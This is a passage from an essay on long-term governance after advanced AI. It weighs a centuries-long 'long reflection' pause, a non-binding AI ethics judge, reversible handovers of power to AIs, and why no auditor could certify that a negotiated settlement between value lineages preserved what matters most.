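A general pause would be harder still. MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* reports Hanson's objection that many small local choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib add that an economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 350 times larger after 200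 years, so a pause that long might have to stop even modest growth. Setting aside distant galaxies would be less restrictive, because everyone could carry on as normal elsewhere.

Another option is a judge with no power to enforce its verdicts. In the version of the long reflection that Goldstein and Salib consider liberal, an AI reflects on ethics and defends its conclusions in public debate, but nobody has to obey. They doubt that it would persuade many people. Bentham's Bulldog has a similar worry, since people who decide that eating meat is wrong often keep eating it. If the AI were right 90% of the time but persuaded the owners of only a tenth of the resources, it would add at most 0.09 to the value of the future. That may be small, but the AI's mistakes would also do far less damage than if it could enforce its verdicts.

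Bentham's Bulldog also suggests making any early handover reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. The AIs would have to respect that process, and people would have to recognise that the AIs had made a moral mistake. That would be difficult if people had handed over power because the AIs understood morality better than they did.

### Nobody to check the result

Suppose a settlement works as planned and every lineage reports that it got 90% of what it wanted. An auditor could confirm that each galaxy had its agreed owner and that nobody had broken a promise, but the findings would be the same whether one lineage had the right values or all of them had missed something important. A lineage could call the outcome good, but only by its own standards, and without a judge nobody in the settlement has the authority to certify that what matters most has survived.

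A judge could issue such a certificate even after picking the wrong moral view. An observer who is 60% confident in one view and 40% in another can still estimate how much value the settlement preserves. But someone with different moral views would get a different figure from the same records, and neither of them could use the treaty to determine which figure was closer to the truth.
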